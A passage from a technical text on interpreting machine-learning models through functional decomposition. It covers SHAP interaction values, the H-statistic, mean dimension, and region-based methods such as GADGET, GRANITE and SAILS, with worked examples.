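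The result depends entirely on the predictor's behavior at points such as (1, 1), which never occur. Observational SHAP values do not use these points, and they give x1 full credit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep the interventional version but shuffle every column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values. In the small example, shuffling produces cases such as (1, 1), where the SHAP value of x1 is −2.5, and its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.4.

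Shuffling each feature's values independently across cases can produce combinations that no real case has. A feature can be dropped without changing f on any of the combinations shuffling can produce if and only if its SHAP value is zero on all of them. A small average absolute SHAP value over the shuffled data also limits the error from dropping the feature, and this holds for KernelSHAP's output even if it approximates the exact SHAP values poorly. The guarantee helps in deciding which features to discard but not in ranking the rest, since a feature may score high only because it affects predictions for combinations that never occur in real cases.

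### SHAP interaction values

A single number per feature is simple, but Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, acknowledge that it merges main effects with interactions. Lundberg, Erion and Lee had proposed a partial remedy in 2018, which assigns a value to each pair of features as well. It starts from the difference

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j) + v(S)

and averages it over sets S of the other features. The weights treat the pair as one player who joins the others in random order. The difference contains every component that includes both i and j and otherwise only features in S. A component f_T therefore counts only if its other features join before the pair, which has probability 1/(|T| − 1). The value for the pair is

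Σ f_T(x_T)/(|T| − 1), summed over all sets T that contain i and j

Each of the two features gets half of this. Subtracting all of a feature's halves from its SHAP value gives its main effect. The table shows the results for the three-feature example.

| Features | Full decomposition | SHAP interaction values | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | x1 − x1x2x3/6 | x1 + x1x2/2 + x1x2x3/3 |
| x2 | x2 | x2 − x1x2x3/6 | x2 + x1x2/2 + x1x2x3/3 |
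| x3 | x3 | x3 − x1x2x3/6 | x3 + x1x2x3/3 |
| x1, x2 | x1x2 | x1x2 + x1x2x3/2 | |
| x1, x3 | 0 | x1x2x3/2 | |
| x2, x3 | 0 | x1x2x3/2 | |
| x1, x2, x3 | x1x2x3 | | |

Together, the values for the pairs include more than the whole three-way interaction, so the excess is subtracted from the main effects. As a result, the "main effect" of x1 still depends on x2 and x3, and x1 and x3 appear to have a two-way interaction. Without the three-way term, the second and third columns would be identical. SHAP interaction values from marginal averages are therefore exact components for boosted trees of depth two, but not in general for deeper trees.

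Bordt and von Luxburg extend the method to groups of up to n features. Their n-Shapley values equal the SHAP values for n = 1, the SHAP interaction values for n = 2, and the full decomposition when n is the number of features. With marginal averages, the n-Shapley values recover the components exactly if n is at least the number of features in the predictor's largest interaction.

Computing time can be an obstacle. For a dataset on kidney disease with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose methods would need almost two days of processor time for SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values. Their algorithm for trees avoids this by using the trees' structure, but for other models an analyst may be able to compute interaction values for only a few pairs of features.

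Reporting interactions is especially useful when the output scale creates them. Langbein and colleagues prove that a standard survival model can be additive in the logarithm of the momentary risk and still have interactions in the predicted probability of survival, because the conversion between them is nonlinear. A doctor who asks about the probability of survival would find these interactions spread over the SHAP values of the individual features. Langbein and colleagues therefore estimate the interactions separately, up to a chosen order and at each point in time.

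### Regions where explanations agree

If f is additive and the features are independent, a feature's main effect, its SHAP value and the sum of all components that contain it are equal. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) use this to find groups of cases for which different explanations agree. They prove that two explanations with the same value function can differ only because of interactions. When two explanations differ only in whether the value function is marginal or conditional, any disagreement comes from dependence between the features.

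One example in the GRANITE paper contains the term 3x1x2, where x2 is independent of x1 and equally likely to be −1 or 1. Over all cases, this term gives x1 a main effect of 0, a SHAP value of 1.5x1x2 and a full effect of 3x1x2. Among the cases with x2 = 1, all three are 3x1. GRANITE searches for regions like this, where the explanations agree, using a decision tree that chooses each split to reduce their disagreement as much as possible. It then computes the explanations separately within each region.

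On the bicycle data, the table shows how much disagreement remained for boosted trees, as a percentage of the disagreement without any splits.

| Explanations compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects and full effects | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Marginal and conditional main effects | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Marginal and conditional permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

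Three levels of splits allow up to eight regions, few enough for someone to read. For the first comparison, Herbinger and colleagues found that splitting by working day and hour explained much of the disagreement, consistent with the interactions Hiabu and colleagues had found.

Agreement within regions moves the interaction into the definition of the regions. In the example with 3x1x2, x2 is constant within each region, so it has no effect there, but it determines whether x1 raises or lowers the prediction. The tree's splits are therefore part of the explanation. Herbinger and colleagues note that the method works best when effects change abruptly. For the product of two independent standard normal features, splitting at x2 = 0 leaves 36% of the interaction's variance, and reducing it much further takes many more regions.

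## Measuring how much of a model is interaction

An analyst who wants to explain a model with one curve per feature needs to know how much those curves leave out. Some scores measure this for a pair of features, and others measure it for the whole model.

### The superset index

The superset index of a pair, which Hooker introduced in 2004, is the total variance of all components that contain both features. In the three-feature example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 with independent standard normal features, each of the five components has variance 1, so the total variance is 5. The index of x1 and x2 is 2 because both features appear in x1x2 and x1x2x3. The index of x1 and x3 is 1 because x1x2x3 is the only component that contains both.

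Estimating the index does not require computing any components. For x1 and x2, one redraws each feature separately and then both together, and calculates

¼ E[(f(x1, x2, x3) − f(x1′, x2, x3) − f(x1, x2′, x3) + f(x1′, x2′, x3))²]

Every component that lacks x1 or x2 cancels, leaving (x1 − x1′)(x2 − x2′)(1 + x3) inside the square. Its mean square is 2 · 2 · 2 = 8, and a quarter of that is 2.

Fumagalli and colleagues applied the index to boosted trees that predict house prices in California. Median income had almost no main effect but a strong full effect, which counts everything that involves the feature. Judging by the pairwise values, this gap came mainly from higher-order interactions with latitude and longitude. Someone who looked only at main effects would have dismissed a feature that the model relies on heavily. However, because the features are dependent, these values also include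 covariances. The covariances made the interaction of latitude and longitude negative, which is impossible for a variance, and they may also explain part of the gap for median income.

### The mean dimension

The mean dimension summarizes the whole model in one number, the average size of its components weighted by their variance:

mean dimension = Σ |S| Var(f_S) / Var(f)

The three-feature example has three components of size one, one of size two and one of size three, so its mean dimension is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/5 = 8/5. The mean dimension is 1 for an additive predictor and d for a predictor that consists only of an interaction among all d features.

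The total index of a feature includes every component that contains it, so the sum of the total indices counts each component once for each of its features. Dividing this sum by the variance of f gives the mean dimension. In the example, the mean dimension is (3 + 3 + 2)/5. This identity reduces a sum over 2^d − 1 components to a sum over d features.

A low mean dimension limits how much of the variance interactions among many features can account for. Components of k or more features account for at most (mean dimension − 1)/(k − 1) of the variance, and main effects account for at least 2 minus the mean dimension.

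Like the components, the mean dimension depends on the feature distribution. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) gives a formula for the mean dimension of a product of independent features. With ten features of variance 1, the mean dimension is 10 if the features have mean 0, about 5 if they have mean 1, and only 1.05 if they have mean 10. With a mean of 10, each feature varies by only about a tenth of its value, and a product is nearly additive over such a small range.

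Hoyt and Owen measured mean dimension in a small neural network that recognized handwritten digits from 784 pixels with 98.5% accuracy. The network computes a score for each digit, then converts the ten scores to probabilities with softmax. The mean dimension of the scores was between 1.35 and 1.92 for all ten digits and 13 pixel distributions. By the bound above, interactions among 100 or more pixels carried less than 1% of the scores' variance. The probabilities had much higher mean dimensions, from 3.4 to 8.8 when each pixel came from its own distribution over all images. Much of this interaction comes from the output scale, because softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products.

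All 13 distributions treated the pixels as independent, so the network was evaluated on noisy images unlike any real digit. One estimate for the digit 1 was 936, although the maximum possible value is 784. The estimate was unstable because it involved dividing by the variance of that digit's probability, which was tiny on such images. Some estimates took about 785 million predictions per distribution.

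Later work tracked mean dimension as networks trained. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that it rose until it reached a plateau, and that it grew with the number of layers up to a point. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) treats it as a marker of complexity and says its major drawback is the amount of computation it requires. For features that are −1 or 1, that paper connects it with total influence, a quantity from the analysis of Boolean functions. If the output is also −1 or 1, total influence is the average number of features that would each change the output if flipped on its own. In O'Donnell's selection function, one feature determines which of two others is copied to the output. Flipping any one of the three changes the output half of the time, so the total influence is 3/2, which is also the mean dimension.

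### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a score based on partial dependence. After shifting each partial dependence function so that it averages to zero over the data, they compute

H² = Σ (F_12 − F_1 − F_2)² / Σ F_12²

with both sums over the rows of the data. The numerator measures the interaction component of the pair, and the denominator measures the pair's joint effect, including both main effects. H² is therefore the fraction of the joint effect that the two separate curves fail to capture. For x1 and x2 in the three-feature example, the joint effect is x1 + x2 + x1x2, with variance 3, so H² is 1/3. A similar formula compares a three-way interaction with the joint effect of its three features.

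| Features | Own component, share of variance | Superset index, share of variance | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

An analyst who computed H only for pairs would miss all of x3's interactions. Friedman and Popescu therefore start with a single-feature version of H, which measures a feature's interactions of every order together. Its value for x3 is 1/5.

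Dividing by the joint effect makes H large when the main effects are weak. In the predictor 10x3 + 0.01x1x2, the interaction of x1 and x2 accounts for a millionth of the variance, but H² is 1. In 10x1 + 10x2 + x1x2, the interaction has 10,000 times as much variance, but H² is only 0.005. Friedman and Popescu knew that an interaction with a high H may have little influence, and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model to find the influential ones. *REPID* (2022) proves that the main effects of the two features influence H.

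H can mislead when many features are irrelevant. In a simulation in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), H indicated strong interactions among pure noise features, and most of these disappeared when H was computed without its denominator. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) explains why a better-fitting model may not help. If a spurious interaction surface shrinks to a thousandth of its height without changing shape, its H stays the same. Main effects also lower the scores of the true pairs, and the number of irrelevant pairs grows with the square of the number of irrelevant features.

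Correlation distorts H as well. For x1x2 with standard normal features, both partial dependence curves are flat at every correlation, so H² is always 1. Yet at a correlation of 0.9, the hierarchically orthogonal interaction accounts for only about 1% of the variance. H² can also exceed 1. For (x1 − x2)² with correlation 0.5, the interaction component has variance 5 and the predictor has variance 2, so H² is 2.5. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) lists the lack of an upper bound among the drawbacks of H, along with the absence of agreed thresholds for a strong interaction and unstable estimates from small samples of rows.

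A model can contain interactions that don't exist in the world. If an outcome depends nonlinearly on x1, a tree ensemble can approximate the curve with splits on x1 and a correlated feature together. To judge whether an interaction could have arisen by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit a purely additive model, shuffle its errors among the cases and add them back to its predictions. They then train the full model on these artificial outcomes and record H. Repeating this shows how large H gets when the outcomes contain no interactions.

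The procedure was tested on 5,000 cases with 100 features, only eight of which mattered. It correctly identified a three-way interaction among x1, x2 and x3 and a separate interaction between x4 and x5. These features were independent, so the test did not include the harder case of correlated features.

### Curves that describe nobody

Strong interaction can make a main-effect curve misleading even if the estimate is exact. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses an outcome that equals 3x1 + x3 when x3 is positive and −3x1 + x3 otherwise, plus noise. The features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slopes of 3 and −3 average to zero, so the main effect of x1 is zero everywhere, although moving x1 from −1 to 1 changes every noise-free outcome by 6. The interaction accounts for 90% of the function's variance.

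Their remedy, GADGET, splits the data into regions where the interaction is small and draws a separate curve in each. It starts with one curve per case, which shows how that case's prediction changes with x1 when its other features stay fixed. It shifts each curve to average zero, so only interactions can make the curves differ. It then tries every split on every candidate feature and keeps the one that brings the curves within each region closest to their average. It repeats this until further splits help too little.

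For a neural network trained on 500 cases from the example, one split at x3 = −0.003 removed 98.6% of the differences between the curves for x1. Within the two resulting regions, the curves were close to the lines 3x1 and −3x1.

GADGET also works on real data. For a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, one split by working day removed 88% of the differences for the hour and working day features. For a model of the risk of violent reoffending, four regions defined by age and number of earlier crimes removed 86%. Predicted risk differed more by ethnicity and gender in two of these regions (people over 32 with many earlier crimes, and younger people with few) than in the other two. An auditor who looked only at average curves would have missed this. A spam filter with 57 features was harder to simplify, and five regions removed 67% of the differences for the 12 features that Herbinger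 and colleagues had identified as interacting.

The choice of curve matters when features are correlated. In a variant of the artificial example with correlation 0.9, GADGET with partial dependence chose the wrong feature for its first split of a neural network in 30% of runs. With accumulated local effects, which avoid extrapolation, it always chose the right one.

### Finding the form of an interaction

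GADGET's regions, like GRANITE's, are only a rough approximation when the effect of one feature changes gradually with the value of another. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) instead try to recover the form of each pairwise interaction.

SAILS divides the range of one feature, say x1, into intervals. For each case, it computes the slope of the prediction across the interval that contains the case's x1 value. In the predictor x1³ + x2 + 0.5x1x2, the slope is 3x1² + 0.5x2, so among cases with the same x1 it varies only through the interaction with x2. In each interval, SAILS fits the slopes with a sum of smooth curves, one for each other feature, and tests which curves differ from zero. Because the slopes come from a fixed function without random noise, Heiß and colleagues treat the p-values as a rough guide.

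The curves also show the form of the interaction. If the curve for x2 is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in x1. If the curve keeps its shape but changes in height, the interaction is a function of x1 times a function of x2. Otherwise, SAILS reconstructs the interaction by adding up the curves across the intervals.

In simulations with independent features and only pairwise interactions, SAILS classified the interactions perfectly. It still detected interactions reliably when features were correlated, but recognizing products became much harder. Interactions among three or more features also interfered with recognizing products, even for features that weren't involved in those interactions.

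The three-feature example shows why. The slope in x1 is 1 + x2 + x2x3, and its best approximation by a sum of separate curves is 1 + x2. SAILS would therefore detect the interaction of x1 and x2 but miss x3. The curves would explain only half of the variance of the slopes, which is a warning sign. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking this fit.

Heiß and colleagues applied the method to boosted trees that predict electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the feature of interest. The curves explained 96% of the variance of the slopes on average. All six other features interacted with radiation, and none of the interactions was clearly linear or a product. Predicted consumption was higher when radiation and temperature were both low or both high. They attribute the first to lighting and heating and the second to cooling, which is plausible, although the method describes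 only the model.

### How much low-order components capture

These methods would be of little use if most of a model's variance came from interactions among many features. In the tests described earlier, Ferrere and colleagues needed nothing beyond main effects and pairwise interactions to reproduce at least 85% of the variance in the predictions of boosted trees and neural networks. The same was true of two kinds of models built to be additive or nearly so. On census data about income, main effects alone reproduced 91% of the variance for boosted trees and 94% for a neural network.

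Some of the missing variance is estimation error. One of their California house-price models was a sum of single-feature functions, so main effects should have explained all of its variance, but the estimate reached only 94%, and the other 6% is error. Bénard's TreeHFD, which uses the structure of the trees, left at most 3% unexplained on nine datasets. Ferrere and colleagues note that their results do not rule out higher-order effects. Main effects explained almost nothing in their earlier poker example, which shows that some tasks depend on higher-order effects.

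Low-order components can account for nearly all of the variance and still be far off for a few cases. Suppose the bank's model uses ten independent warning signs, each equally likely to be 1 (present) or −1 (absent), and its risk score is their sum, plus 10 if all ten are present. Main effects account for 99% of the variance, and the mean dimension is 1.04. But for the one applicant in 1,024 with all ten warning signs, the score is 20, while the constant and main effects add up to about 10.1. Adding pairwise interactions would barely reduce this error. An analyst can look for such applicants by subtracting the low-order components from each prediction and examining the largest remainders, but will find only combinations that occur in the data.
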